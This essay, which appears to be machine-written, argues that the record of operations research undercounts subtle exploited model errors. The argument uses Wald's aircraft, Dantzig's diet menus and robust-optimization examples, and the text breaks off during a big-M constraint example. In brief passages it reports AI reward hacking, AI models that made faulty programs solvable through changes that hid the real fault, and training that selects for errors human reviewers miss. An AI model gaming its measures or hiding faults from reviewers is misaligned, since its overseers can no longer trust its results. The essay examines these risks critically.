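# Survivorship and visibility bias in the evidence that exploited model errors are manageable

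## The inference from operations research and the objection to it

Operations research uses mathematical models and optimization to choose schedules, routes, stock levels, prices and the like. The field took shape in military planning during the 1940s and spread to airlines, factories, hospitals and shops. Its main tool is the solver, software that finds the decision that scores best under a stated objective and constraints. Because no model matches the world exactly, solvers tend to choose decisions that their models overrate. Operations researchers have worked with this tendency for about eighty years and have recorded few disasters. That history is a reason to doubt that the same tendency is dangerous in AI systems, but only if the recorded errors are a fair sample of the errors that occurred.

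### How a search finds the errors in a model

A solver needs a model before it can start. *The First Step of Decision Making* (2026), a paper on automating the building of models, divides a model into decision variables (the quantities the solver may set), parameters (the data), objectives (the score) and constraints (the limits that any plan must respect). The paper deals with specification errors, which arise when someone turns a client's loose description into these four parts. A solver cannot correct these errors, because it uses whatever numbers it receives and applies only the limits that someone wrote down.

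A hypothetical workshop has 120 hours of labour a week. A table takes 4 hours and earns 60 dollars, and a chair takes 2 hours and earns 20. The solver maximizes $60t + 20c$ subject to $4t + 2c \le 120$, and the answer is 30 tables, which earn 1,800 dollars. Suppose a clerk mistakenly enters 1 hour for a chair. The solver then calculates that 120 chairs fit into the week and earn 2,400 dollars, so it drops tables altogether. The workshop can actually finish only 60 chairs, which earn 1,200 dollars. If the clerk had instead entered 3 hours, chairs would have seemed even less profitable per hour, and the plan would still have been 30 tables.

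The clerk's slip is a model error, meaning a difference between the model (its data, objective or constraints) and the situation it represents. It is also an exploited error, because it makes a decision look better than it is, so the solver chooses it. The solver ranks decisions only by score, so a mistake that inflates a decision's score moves that decision up the ranking. A mistake that lowers a score can do harm only if the decision was the best one available.

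### The optimizer's curse

Random error in unbiased estimates is enough to make the chosen option look better than it is, even without a clerical mistake, as Smith and Winkler (2006) showed for decision analysis in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose a firm compares three projects that are all truly worth zero. It estimates each one independently, with a normally distributed error of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and picks the project with the highest estimate. That estimate averages about 0.85, so the firm expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four projects and 1.54 with ten. A solver may compare millions of plans, but extrapolating from these figures could overstate its disappointment. The estimates for those plans usually share data, so their errors are positively correlated, and Smith and Winkler point out that positive correlation shrinks the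 effect.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that covers any number of options with any true values. Write $\mu_i$ for the true value of option $i$ and $V_i$ for its unbiased estimate. Let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate and $j$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j .$$

The left inequality holds because no option is truly worth more than $j$, and the right one holds because no option has a higher estimate than $i^*$. The last term averages zero, since the estimate of $j$ is unbiased. So the first term, the disappointment, averages zero or more.

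Disappointment is greatest when the options have equal true values, and it falls as those values move apart because the truly best option wins more often. The original paper understated the disappointment for options that differ, because of a mistake in the simulation. For three options spaced one standard error apart, it gave a disappointment of 0.22, which Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected to 0.54. At a spacing of two standard errors, they corrected 0.05 to 0.21. The faulty column began at the right value for equal options, 0.85, and fell as expected, and the error stayed in print until Tim Nieman of Geomatrix Consultants pointed it out. No search exploited this mistake, but it is a fair example of an error whose output looks right.

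The curse differs from an exploited error in a model's structure in both its harm and its remedy. In the three-project example, the forecast was wrong but the firm lost nothing by its choice, because every project was worth zero, whereas the workshop loses 600 dollars a week compared with a plan it could have used. An analyst can estimate the size of random error, and Smith and Winkler recommend treating each estimate sceptically by blending it with a prior estimate of value. A general discount of this kind will not reveal a missing constraint or a wrong labour time. If the clerk's 1 hour stays in the data, the solver will return 120 chairs each time it runs.

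### The sceptic's argument

The structural kind of error has a close counterpart in AI called reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its training or test measure without doing the intended task. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how systems that learn by reinforcement (trial and error, with a numerical reward) can converge on unintended solutions that earn a high reward.

A related idea explains why people expect the results to look strange. *Edge instantiation*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, describes the tendency of the highest-scoring solution to lie at an extreme edge of the solution space, where people see a very unnatural instance of what they asked for, or no instance at all. The entry credits the computer scientist Stuart Russell with the underlying observation that maximizing some aspects of a solution tends to drive the unconstrained aspects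 to extreme values.

If exploited errors generally look like that, people will catch them. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, makes an argument from this history. It answers a worry that powerful AI will pursue easily measured goals well past the point where they track what people want. Under the heading of historical precedent, the post recalls that George Dantzig's simplex algorithm suddenly made a wide class of optimization problems solvable in the late 1940s, and that he and his contemporaries used it to great effect, even though it served him absurd menus when he tried it on his own diet. The writer offers this as one of three objections and calls none of them decisive. Extended from Dantzig to the whole field and spelled out in steps, the argument is a reconstruction, and it goes like this:

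1. Solvers exploit errors in their models.
2. Analysts notice when this happens and repair the model.
3. Decades of use, on decisions that mattered, show little serious harm from exploited errors.
4. Loophole-seeking by AI systems is the same phenomenon.
5. So loophole-seeking is an ordinary engineering problem, which competent people can manage by checking results and fixing models.

This is a decent argument. Its first premise is that the mechanism that worries people about AI does occur, and its third is based on experience instead of speculation. Parts of the AI literature have a similar structure. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) found strong evidence that AI systems will exploit misstated goals to some degree. It also cited some deployed systems that had done harm this way, particularly through bias and misinformation, but reported that no catastrophic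 case was known at the time.

The fourth premise is open to dispute on its own. A solver has no information about what its users find convincing, whereas developers train many AI systems on human approval. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that such training selects for research output that appears correct to human judges, and so for errors that human review is unlikely to catch. Even if the analogy holds, the objection still applies to the second and third premises, because they rest on the cases that people know about.

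### The objection

People catch absurd solutions because they look wrong. When an exploited error yields a reasonable-looking decision, nobody has a reason to question it, so the decision goes into use and any harm it does goes unnoticed among ordinary results. Nobody reports the error because nobody knows about it. The known cases will therefore consist largely of errors that someone caught, whether the uncaught ones are rare or common. We would expect a long list of ridiculous plans that analysts rejected and a short list of disasters whether analysts catch nearly everything or only what looks ridiculous. The lists therefore do not establish that analysts catch nearly everything, which the sceptic's argument requires.

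The workshop illustrates two kinds of error. A conspicuous error leads to a decision that looks wrong to a competent person before anyone uses it. The error behind the plan for 120 chairs is conspicuous because the foreman knows that the shop has never finished more than 60 in a week. A subtle error leads to a decision that looks reasonable. If the labour time is corrected but the accounts leave out 15 dollars of later repairs per chair, the model credits each chair with 35 dollars instead of 20. Sixty chairs then appear to earn 2,100 dollars, more than the 1,800 for tables, so the solver again drops tables. The shop can make 60 chairs in a week, so it builds and sells them, and the repair bills arrive months later under another heading. This error costs 600 dollars a week, the same as the conspicuous one would have cost. The plan doesn't look strange, even though it is extreme in the mathematical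 sense, with one product at its maximum and the other at zero.

### Survivorship bias and Wald's aircraft

The objection concerns a selection effect, a distortion that arises when whether a case is observed depends on what it is like. The best-known kind is survivorship bias, in which people study the cases that came through some process and forget that the missing ones differ. The standard example is the work of Abraham Wald, a mathematician in Columbia University's Statistical Research Group, who studied damage to American military aircraft around 1943.

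In the popular version of the story, officers want to armour the fuselage, where returning bombers have the most holes, and Wald tells them to armour the engines, because bombers hit there did not return. Casselman, in *The Legend of Abraham Wald*, found very little evidence for the best parts of this story. Wald's memoranda are highly technical and give the military no advice on what to do. The basic story is well supported, though. Wald's colleague W. Allen Wallis later wrote that the military was inclined to protect the parts that showed the most hits on returning planes, and that Wald devised methods for estimating how vulnerable each part really was.

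The Center for Naval Analyses reprinted the memoranda as *A Method of Estimating Plane Vulnerability Based on Damage of Survivors* (1980), and one of them works through an example with hypothetical data. Of 400 planes on a mission, 359 return: 240 with no hits, 68 with one, 29 with two, 12 with three and 10 with four. Wald assumes that enemy hits account for every loss and that each hit leaves a plane flying with the same probability $q$. Planes that took $j$ hits survive with probability $q^j$, so dividing the share that returned with $j$ hits by $q^j$ recovers the share that must have taken $j$ hits. Added up, these shares must equal the 40 percent of planes that took any hits at all:

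$$\frac{0.170}{q} + \frac{0.072}{q^2} + \frac{0.030}{q^3} + \frac{0.025}{q^4} = 0.4 .$$

The solution is $q = 0.85$. Next he compares each part's share of the holes with its share of the plane's area. The engines make up 26.9 percent of the area but have only 19.3 percent of the hits on returning planes. If hits fall in proportion to area, the chance of surviving a hit to an engine is $(0.193/0.269) \times 0.85$, or about 0.61, so a single engine hit downs the plane about 39 times in 100. A hit to the fuselage, which has a larger share of the holes than of the area, downs it 5 times in 100.

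This inference depends on knowing how hits are distributed over planes in general, and Wald said explicitly that damage to the returning planes cannot show this. He imagined a plane with two areas, where every hole on every returning plane is in the first. The enemy may never hit the second area, or every hit there may be fatal. The returning planes would look the same in either case, so he needed outside information, from the known dispersion of the guns or from a trial with dummy bullets.

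The sceptic's evidence has the same gap. If nearly all known exploited errors produced absurd plans, that could be because solvers seldom exploit errors in ways that look reasonable, or because they often do and nobody finds out. Finding more absurd plans will not show which explanation is right.

Operations researchers are in one way worse placed than Wald, who at least knew that 41 planes were missing. Anyone can look at a decision that contains a subtle error, but people count it as a success. This is better called visibility bias, a close relative of survivorship bias in which the cases still exist but some are much easier to notice than others. Wald's missing planes had, almost by definition, taken the deadliest hits. Subtle errors go unnoticed because they look ordinary, and many of them may be trivial, so the objection removes a reason for confidence without showing that the hidden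 losses are large.

### Where an exploited error can drop out of view

An exploited error has to pass three points before anyone can count it as evidence, and the first is inspection. Before a plan goes into use, somebody usually checks whether it looks plausible. The foreman rejects the plan for 120 chairs at this point and approves the plan for 60.

Results in use might then expose an error that inspection missed, but often they do not, because the workshop never sees what 30 tables would have earned. Smith and Winkler similarly remark that in decisions under uncertainty, the true value of the recommended option is typically never revealed. The decision maker sees one outcome, which reflects both the quality of the decision and luck. The detection rate for a given kind of error is the share of exploited errors of that kind that somebody notices, at inspection or in use.

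Finally, an error that someone notices may still go unrecorded. An analyst may correct the number and carry on, and a firm that lost money because of an error has little reason to publicize it. *The Fifth Column*, a practitioner's 2026 account of a decision support system that succeeded and later collapsed, says that successes take up a disproportionate share of the operations research literature, and calls this a publication bias. The recording rate is the share of exploited errors of a given kind that are both noticed and recorded where others can consult them.

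Some of the cases lost at this last point count against the objection. Analysts who spot an absurd plan and quickly fix it rarely publish the fact, so the literature also omits conspicuous errors that were caught by the checking the sceptic trusts. The strength of the inference depends on how much the recording rate differs between conspicuous and less visible errors, and on how much harm the less visible ones do.

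## What a plausibility check catches

The sceptic's argument relies on plausibility checks, in which a person inspects a solution for anything that looks wrong before anyone uses it. George Dantzig's attempt to plan his own meals is a useful case, because *The Diet Problem* (Dantzig, 1990) describes each menu the computer gave him, what was wrong with it and what he changed.

### Stigler's diet

In 1945 the economist George Stigler published an estimate of the cost of feeding a person adequately for a year. He knew of no method for finding the cheapest diet, so he used a shortcut and got $39.93 in 1939 prices. He did not claim that this was the lowest possible cost. In the autumn of 1947 Jack Laderman of the National Bureau of Standards used Stigler's data to test Dantzig's new simplex algorithm. The problem had 9 equations and 77 unknowns, and nine clerks with desk calculators needed about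 120 man-days to solve it. The cheapest diet cost $39.69, 24 cents less than Stigler's. *Stigler's diet problem* (Gass and Harris, 2001) lists wheat flour, cabbage, spinach, beef liver and dried navy beans among the foods in the cheapest diet.

Stigler wanted a cost and Laderman wanted to try out an algorithm. Nobody intended to live on the diet, so a dreary menu was no reason to reject the answer. But they could check the total cost. Stigler's diet met the requirements for $39.93, so the true optimum could not cost more, and he had given reasons to think it could not cost much less. A result of $60 or $5 would have shown that the clerks had made a mistake. The comparison could have missed an error in the nutritional data, however, because both diets relied on the same data.

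### Four menus from a computer

In the early 1950s a doctor told Dantzig to lose weight. Dantzig, who was working at the RAND Corporation, decided to let its IBM 701 computer choose his meals from more than 500 foods, with a limit of 1,500 calories a day. This time the aim was to avoid hunger, so he needed a measure of how filling each food was. He used the food's weight minus the weight of its water.

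His wife, Anne, was going to cook whatever the computer chose. When he read her the first menu, she called it "a bit weird but conceivable". Then he read her the last item, 500 gallons of vinegar. The data source listed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the program counted its whole weight as filling. He decided vinegar was not a food and removed it.

The data may have contained a second error. For 500 gallons of vinegar to fit into 1,500 calories, the data must have listed it at no more than 3 calories a gallon, when the true figure is several hundred. Either that entry was also wrong or the quantity grew over some forty years of retelling. If the entry was wrong, removing vinegar would have removed both errors without anyone learning of the second.

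The next menu also seemed plausible, except that it included 200 bouillon cubes a day. To see how many he could manage, he dissolved four in a cup of hot water at breakfast and had to spit out the brine. He asked his doctor why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt, and the doctor replied that most people had enough sense not to eat too much. He then capped the cubes at three a day.

The third menu had two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would survive eating that much and offered a couple of cupfuls instead, so he capped bran too. The fourth menu was almost the same, but with two pounds of blackstrap molasses in place of the bran, because the two foods had similar nutritional contents. Anne had had enough. She had seen some good ideas in the menus, and she put him on a diet of her own, on which he lost 22 pounds.

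The faults became less obvious with each repair. Anyone can see that a person cannot drink 500 gallons of vinegar. The amount of bouillon was also absurd, but the diet's inventor still went as far as tasting it, and Anne had to know something about digestion to reject the bran. The repairs were also narrower than the faults. Removing vinegar did not correct the water figures for other foods, and capping bouillon cubes did not limit salt in general. After bran was capped, the program still used dry weight as its measure of fullness, so it chose the next food that scored well.

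The exercise stopped because Anne lost patience, and nobody had shown by then that the model was right. Nobody examined the rest of the first menu either, which she had been ready to cook. Suppose the data listed a vegetable as 60 percent water when it was really 80 percent. The program would calculate twice the true dry weight and might put an ordinary portion of the vegetable on the menu, where Anne would have had no reason to object to it.

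This is one man's humorous memoir about his own dinner, so we cannot use it to estimate how often inspection fails. The setting was also unusually favourable for inspection, because the modeller had to eat what his model recommended. His colleague Ray Fulkerson had pointed out that they normally solved models for other people to follow.

### How analysts inspect a solution

The textbook *Model Building in Mathematical Programming* (Williams, 2013, 5th ed.) distinguishes three results that a linear program can give. The model may be infeasible, meaning that no plan satisfies all its constraints. It may be unbounded, meaning that the objective can improve without limit. Otherwise it is solvable, and the solver returns a plan.

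Unboundedness is the most extreme form of exploited error. It usually means that the modeller left out a physical constraint, perhaps one so obvious that they forgot it. Williams gives the example of a plan that makes a product without using any raw material. The software detects both unboundedness and infeasibility automatically, so nobody has to notice that a result looks odd.

A solvable model is harder to judge. The textbook's first advice is to check the solution against common sense, which may expose obvious nonsense. If the solution seems sensible, the analyst should then compare its objective value with what the organization would expect in practice. Suppose the clerk in the workshop enters 5 hours for a table instead of 4. The solver then returns 24 tables, which earn 1,440 dollars. The owner earned 1,800 dollars last week from 30 tables, so the model must be too strict, and testing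 last week's plan against the constraints will show which one is wrong.

The comparison is less decisive when the model is too generous, as it is with exploited errors. In the version of the workshop where the accounts omit repairs, the solver's plan is to make 60 chairs, with predicted earnings of 2,100 dollars. That is 17 percent more than the owner has been earning. The owner bought the software hoping to earn more, so a moderate increase could be an error or a real improvement, whereas a result below current practice proves that something is wrong with the model. For results beyond anything believed achievable, Williams suggests presenting the plan to managers in plain language and asking them to explain why it is impossible. This is a good way to find a missing physical limit, but it would not have helped here because the shop can make 60 chairs.

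McCarl (1998), in *A Note on Fixing Misbehaving Mathematical Programs*, also regards infeasible and unbounded models as the easy cases, since the solver reports the problem. The difficult case is an "optimal" solution that is unrealistic. To diagnose it, the modeler always needs expectations about the right levels of the variables and shadow prices (how much the objective would improve with one more unit of a resource).

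McCarl's example is a model of two farms that grow crops and feed cattle. He enters the second farm's corn yield in pounds instead of bushels and removes a minimum requirement for cattle sales. The solver still reports an optimum and gives no warning. Its shadow price for land is about 96 dollars on the first farm and 16,160 on the second. To trace the cause, McCarl itemizes the cost of feeding one animal on the second farm: 88 dollars for corn, 40 for hay and 8,080 for land. The land price is clearly the problem, and an analyst who checks what makes the land so valuable will find the error in the corn yield.

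The method works once somebody has judged 16,160 dollars to be unrealistic. That is easy here because a bushel of corn weighs 56 pounds, which makes the error correspondingly large, and because the other farm offers a comparison. If the yield were 10 percent too high, the same calculation would give a slightly high land price that nobody would think to trace. *Introduction and motivation*, in the manual for the modelling package AIMMS, likewise lists questions that analysts ask about a finished model, such as why the objective value differs so much from what they expected and why the shadow prices are so unrealistically high or low. Analysts ask these questions only when a result surprises them.

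Other checks depend less on a result looking surprising. *Model Credibility* (2015), a post on an operations research blog, recommends running test cases whose answers are known independently, asking competent programmers to review the code, and trying extreme inputs to see whether the outputs are plausible. The first two can find an error even when its effects look normal. But these checks mainly test whether the program does what the modeller intended, and the workshop's program would pass them all even though the accounts still omitted the cost of repairs.

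Sensitivity analysis, in which the analyst changes the inputs and sees how the solution changes, can help find an error even when the resulting plan looks normal. Suppose a table earns 15 dollars per hour of labour and a chair takes 2 hours to make. Chairs are then the better product only if each one earns more than 30 dollars, and the figure in the accounts is 35. An owner who learns that the plan is wrong if that figure is more than 5 dollars too high has a good reason to recheck it, even though making 60 chairs looks normal. The analysis doesn't show whether the figure is wrong, and a model with thousands of inputs may have many that matter this much, but it does help the analyst choose what to check based on how much each input affects the plan, instead of on whether anything looks wrong.

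### When a sensible answer counts as proof

McCarl and Spreen (1997), in *Validation of Programming Models*, a chapter of a textbook on mathematical programming, say that modellers often validate their models only superficially. Validation by results systematically compares the model's output with real outcomes, while validation by construct asserts that the model is valid because somebody built it properly. One of the usual grounds for that assertion is that trial results do not contradict what the modeller, the user or the experts believe about reality. Most validation exercises for these models stop at validation by construct. McCarl and Spreen object that this assumes validity without testing it.

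As early as 1979, Marcuse, Pilati and Sparrow, in *Validation Issues*, described the works in mathematician Saul Gass's bibliography on model evaluation as treating a model as valid when it gives the results one would expect. Gass (1983), in *Decision-Aiding Models*, reported that analysts and users were questioning whether the methods of operations research, which began in operational and technological settings, could meet the demands of public policy.

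Modelers have a practical reason to stop at a plausibility check. McCarl and Spreen say that the ultimate test of a model that recommends decisions is whether the decision maker relies on it, but that such trials are usually too slow and expensive, which is often why people built a model at all. Even when a trial takes place, reliance is weak evidence about subtle errors, since the workshop's owner, for example, would happily rely on the plan for 60 chairs.

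Inspection therefore catches errors according to how strange the resulting decision looks, which is only loosely related to how much harm it would do. The vinegar was the most conspicuous error in the diet and the least dangerous, because nobody could have followed the instruction. Two pounds of bran was more dangerous, since a determined dieter might have tried it. The workshop's two errors were equally costly, but the foreman stops only one. Strangeness is still some guide to harm, because a plan far from normal practice can often do more damage. But the inspector sees only the plan, so a more harmful error gets extra scrutiny only if the harm is visible there.

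How strange a decision must look before a reviewer stops it depends partly on how many the reviewer has to check. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) describes a British retailer whose four forecasters were responsible for more than 26,000 sales forecasts a week. If each worked 40 hours, they had about 22 seconds per forecast, and they adjusted about 8 percent of the forecasts. Fatigue probably matters too. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings adjust more of the early forecasts and let the later ones through unchanged, which is anecdotal but plausible.

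Inspectors also need something to compare the plan with. For an existing factory, they can use last week's output, which they know is possible. Williams notes that a model for a new situation, such as choosing where to build a plant, may have no such reference, which can make it harder to test. He recommends working out a reasonable solution by rule of thumb, roughly as Stigler had done for the diet. Decisions about new situations can also be the largest and the hardest to reverse.

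### How often people are right to intervene

Companies that let planners override software have produced some evidence on how well people can tell a bad recommendation from a good one. Most of it concerns sales forecasts, which companies use to make stock and production decisions. These forecasts usually look ordinary, so the evidence is relevant to the cases where it is most doubtful that inspection can catch errors.

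Fildes and Goodwin collected more than 60,000 forecasts from the retailer and three other companies, in food, pharmaceuticals and cleaning products. At the other three companies, planners' adjustments reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. Large adjustments tended to help, probably because people make them only when they have good information about a coming event. Small ones did little and sometimes made forecasts less accurate. In more than a third of the upward adjustments, planners raised forecasts that they should have lowered. If the companies had banned upward adjustments and kept the downward ones, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

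The paper also describes why a real anomaly may not alarm an expert: people readily find an explanation for any movement in a graph, even a random one. It repeats a story about a Nobel laureate who noticed an oddity in an economic series and drew on his expertise to publish a hypothesis explaining it. The oddity turned out to be the result of an arithmetic error.

Later studies also found mixed results. Khosrowabadi, Hoberg and Imdahl examined 30 million forecasts that an AI system made for a large European grocer. Planners changed roughly 5 percent of them, and only half of the changes were improvements, according to *Trust the machine! Enhancing the cooperation of humans and AI*, a summary from KLU, the university where two of the researchers worked. When planners knew something the system didn't, such as a local event or a competitor's actions, the chance of an improvement rose above 70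 percent. Planners were also more likely to change forecasts for expensive products, so they gave some weight to the stakes. In an experiment at a car parts retailer, *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override* found that merchants' overrides of a decision tool reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. The overrides raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones.

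These results show that when a trained person feels an ordinary-looking number is wrong, the feeling is often mistaken unless it comes from specific knowledge that the software lacks. Inspection may still be useful, because a planner with a poor record on small forecast changes can be excellent at rejecting an absurdly large order. The results also leave out the harmful errors that planners looked at and accepted, so the overall quality of inspection is hard to measure. Optimized plans may give inspectors more to find than forecasts do, because a solver, unlike a forecasting system, searches for the errors that most improve its apparent results.

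False alarms limit how strict a plausibility check can be. An optimized plan is useful because it differs from what people would have done anyway. An inspector who rejects everything unfamiliar will stop more exploited errors, but will also reject the genuine improvements that the firm bought the software to find. To get those improvements, the firm has to let some odd-looking plans through.

### Repairs that reach the cause

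The sceptic has a good reply to much of this. Experts with local knowledge do notice small oddities, as the grocer's planners did. An absurd solution can also serve as an early warning, because it draws attention to a weak part of the model, and fixing that part can remove its subtle errors too. If Dantzig had added a limit on salt, he would have dealt with the bouillon cubes and with every other salty food, including any that would have appeared in believable amounts. A check for foods listed with no water might have found other bad entries besides the one for vinegar.

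Williams observes that a solver tends to use resources up to their limits, so its solution is likely to break any physical restriction the modeller forgot, which reveals the omission. He suggests solving the model several times with different objectives, even artificial ones, to test as many constraints as possible. He also recommends giving each variable a generous upper bound and treating any variable that reaches its bound as suspect. Analysts can apply these routines, and McCarl's software for finding the faulty part of a model, to every model they build. The field has therefore learned from its absurd solutions and applied the lessons to many models that never produced one.

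How much a plausibility check protects depends on whether analysts repair the cause of an error or only its symptom. *Solver-in-the-Loop* (Ao, Simchi-Levi and Wang, 2026) tested 26 AI models on repairing linear programs that planted errors had made infeasible. The best one, a small model trained for the task, got the program to solve within five steps in 95.3 percent of cases, but on average it identified only 62.4 percent of the conflicting constraints. Models trained without a penalty for irrelevant repairs often made the program solvable through indirect changes that hid the real fault. Human analysts may well diagnose better, but the models did not have to detect the errors themselves, because the solver flagged every one.

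Suppressing an implausible result without correcting the error behind it can make matters worse, because it removes the warning. McCarl and Spreen describe modellers who add constraints that keep the solution close to past outcomes. They advise doing this only when absolutely necessary, and never before initial testing. Suppose the workshop's foreman sees the plan for 120 chairs and, instead of looking for the wrong labour time, tells the clerk to allow no more than 20 chairs a week. The solver returns 25 tables and 20 chairs, with a profit of 1,900 dollars. That looks like a normal week's work, with slightly more profit than the usual 1,800. But the plan needs 140 hours of labour, and the shop has 120. The solver accepts it because the data still contain the clerk's wrong figure of 1 hour per chair.

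## Exploited errors that look reasonable

The foreman's cap on chairs made a faulty plan look normal, but a solver can also produce such a plan without anyone intervening. Suppose a dieter has two foods to choose from, allows himself 1,500 calories a day and, like Dantzig, wants the greatest possible dry weight of food. Food A contains 0.20 pounds of dry matter per 100 calories, but the data list it at 0.25. Food B is correctly listed at 0.22. The solver therefore chooses only A and predicts $15 \times 0.25 = 3.75$ pounds. The dieter actually gets 3.00 pounds, less than the 3.30 he would have got from B.

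Nothing on this menu looks strange. A is an ordinary food, and the calories add up to 1,500. A diet of one food is monotonous, but the correct menu also has only one food. To discover the error, the dieter would have to dry and weigh his dinner or check the entry for A against another source.

A bigger error would have been easier to catch and no more harmful. The solver chooses B until the entry for A passes 0.22, which is 10 percent above the true value. Beyond that point the dieter always gets 0.30 pounds less dry food, however wrong the entry is. If a misplaced decimal point had turned 0.25 into 2.5, the solver would have chosen the same menu and predicted 37.5 pounds of dry food from 1,500 calories. Anyone who read that forecast would have looked for the mistake, as Dantzig did with the vinegar.

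### Small inaccuracies in large models

A real model may contain thousands of entries, and few of them are exact. *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2000) examined how small inaccuracies affect optimal plans, using 90 linear programs from NETLIB, a public library of test problems for solvers. A later survey, *Robust optimization* (Ben-Tal and Nemirovski, 2002), works through one of these programs in detail.

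The program, PILOT4, has 1,000 variables and 410 constraints. Constraint 372 requires a weighted sum of 28 variables to reach at least 23.387405. Most of the weights are numbers like 8.598819, which look like measurements of some technical process. Nobody is likely to know such a quantity to seven digits, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski assumed that the weights were accurate to three or four. They held fixed the optimal plan from CPLEX, a commercial solver, and changed the uncertain weights by up to 0.01 percent.

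In the worst case, the sum fell short by 450 percent of the required value, which puts it at about −82 instead of 23.4. With independent random changes of the same size, the shortfall reached 150 percent with probability 0.18. (The survey prints "at most 150%", but it must mean "at least". Random changes raise the sum as often as they lower it, so the constraint still holds at least half the time.)

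An error of one part in ten thousand can do this because the sum is a small difference between large amounts. A worst-case shortfall of 105 units from changes of 0.01 percent implies that the absolute values of the uncertain terms add up to more than a million. The plan resembles a firm with receipts and costs of about 500,000 each and a profit of 23. If receipts are 0.01 percent lower than expected and costs 0.01 percent higher, the firm loses 77. The objective does not penalize a plan for depending on such a close cancellation, so the solver will choose it for even a slight improvement in the score.

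Across the whole collection, Ben-Tal and Nemirovski treated a coefficient as exact if it appeared in an equality constraint or equaled a fraction with a denominator of 100 or less. They treated all the others as uncertain and changed them at random by up to 0.01 percent. In 13 of the 90 problems, the original plan then broke at least one constraint by more than 50 percent of its required value.

These results show that optimal plans can be fragile, but they don't show that a fragile plan harmed anyone. The researchers assumed the data errors, never compared a coefficient with its true value, and did not observe any decision in use. Expressing a violation as a percentage of the required value can also make it sound worse than it is. A shortfall of 105 units may not matter in a process that handles a million, and an operator might correct it during a normal working day. Of the 90 plans, 77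 did not break any constraint by as much as half.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski recalculated the fragile plans to withstand errors of 0.1 percent, ten times the size used in the test, and never lost more than 1 percent of the objective. This is the most encouraging finding for the sceptic, because it means that an organization that thinks of the problem can fix it with little loss. But it also means that the fragile plans improved the objective by at most 1 percent while risking large violations, and a manager looking at the better total would have seen no sign of that risk.

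### An antenna that works only on paper

The survey also contains a design problem in which tiny errors ruin the result. An antenna consists of 40 concentric rings, and the designer chooses how strongly to weight the signal from each. The response should be between 0.9 and 1 for directions 77 to 90 degrees above the plane of the rings. From 0 to 70 degrees it should be as small as possible, so the solver minimizes the sidelobe level, which is the largest response in that range.

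The optimal design has an excellent sidelobe level of 0.018. But each weight corresponds to a physical device that nobody can build perfectly, so Ben-Tal and Nemirovski simulated 100 antennas whose weights were each off by a random amount of up to 0.1 percent. Their sidelobe levels ranged from 97 to 536, which means an antenna could respond hundreds of times more strongly to directions it should ignore than it was supposed to respond to its target.

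This error would be hard to spot in the diagram of the planned response, but an engineer who looked at the weights would probably notice it. For errors of 0.1 percent to produce a response of 536, the weights must average more than 4,000 in size, and they must cancel almost perfectly to give a response of about 1, which an experienced designer might well find suspicious. How subtle an error is can depend on which part of the output people examine, and users of a large planning model usually see a summary.

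A third example, the design of a truss, involves an omission rather than an inaccurate number. A truss is a frame of thin bars, and the solver distributes a fixed amount of material among them to minimize compliance, a measure of how much the frame gives under a specified load. The resulting frame is very stiff under that load, but its compliance is 17 times higher under a different force only one hundredth as large. The model included only one load, so bars that would have resisted other forces did not improve the score. Designing for small occasional forces as well raised the compliance under the main load by only about 0.2 percent.

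### What robust optimization can and cannot repair

The method behind these repairs is robust optimization, which requires a plan to satisfy its constraints for every value of the data within a stated range. Suppose a constraint says that $\sum_j a_j x_j$ must be at least $b$, and each coefficient $a_j$ may be wrong by up to $\delta_j$ in either direction. The worst combination of errors lowers the sum by $\sum_j \delta_j |x_j|$, so the robust version of the constraint is

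$$\sum_j a_j x_j - \sum_j \delta_j |x_j| \ge b .$$

The subtracted term grows with the size of the quantities, so a plan like the one for PILOT4 needs a wide safety margin. The solver can provide that margin or find a plan that relies less on cancellation. A standard trick for handling the absolute values keeps the problem a linear program, so it is still easy to solve.

Guarding against the worst combination can be too cautious when the errors are independent, because they will rarely all go the wrong way at once. A second version instead subtracts a multiple $\Omega$ of the sum's standard deviation. If the errors are normally distributed, setting $\Omega$ to 5.24 keeps the probability of a violation below one in a million. For the antenna, the worst-case version gave a sidelobe level of 0.110 and the second version gave 0.065. With weight errors of up to 2 percent, the second design never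 exceeded 0.0712 in the simulations. The original design achieved 0.018 on paper, though nobody could have built it. Compared with that figure, robustness worsened the result much more here than in the NETLIB problems.

Both versions need an estimate of how wrong the data might be. In the two-food diet, suppose the analyst allows for an error of 20 percent in every entry. The robust calculation values A at $0.25 \times 0.8 = 0.20$ pounds and B at $0.22 \times 0.8 = 0.176$. It still wrongly chooses A, although it now accurately predicts that the dieter will get 3.00 pounds. If the analyst knows that the figure for B is accurate to within 5 percent, the calculation values B at 0.209 and switches to it. So the method can correct the decision if the analyst knows which numbers are less reliable.

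Ben-Tal and Nemirovski restrict the second version to cases where there are strong reasons to believe that the errors are random and very large ones are rare. Neither a clerk's slip nor a cost missing from the accounts fits that description. To protect the workshop against the missing repair bills, someone would have had to allow for the 35-dollar profit per chair being 15 dollars too high. Anyone who suspected an error that large would probably have looked up the repair bills instead.

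### A closed warehouse that still ships

Some exploited errors come from the solver's arithmetic even when every number in the model is right. They occur in integer programming, where some variables must be whole numbers. A variable $y$ that can only be 0 or 1 often represents a yes/no decision, such as whether to open a warehouse. If $x$ is the flow of goods out of the warehouse, the modeller may link the two with

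$$x \le 1{,}000{,}000\,y .$$

When $y$ is 0 nothing can leave, and when $y$ is 1 the limit is too high to matter. Modellers call this a big-M constraint, after the large number $M$. The objective includes the fixed cost of opening multiplied by $y$.

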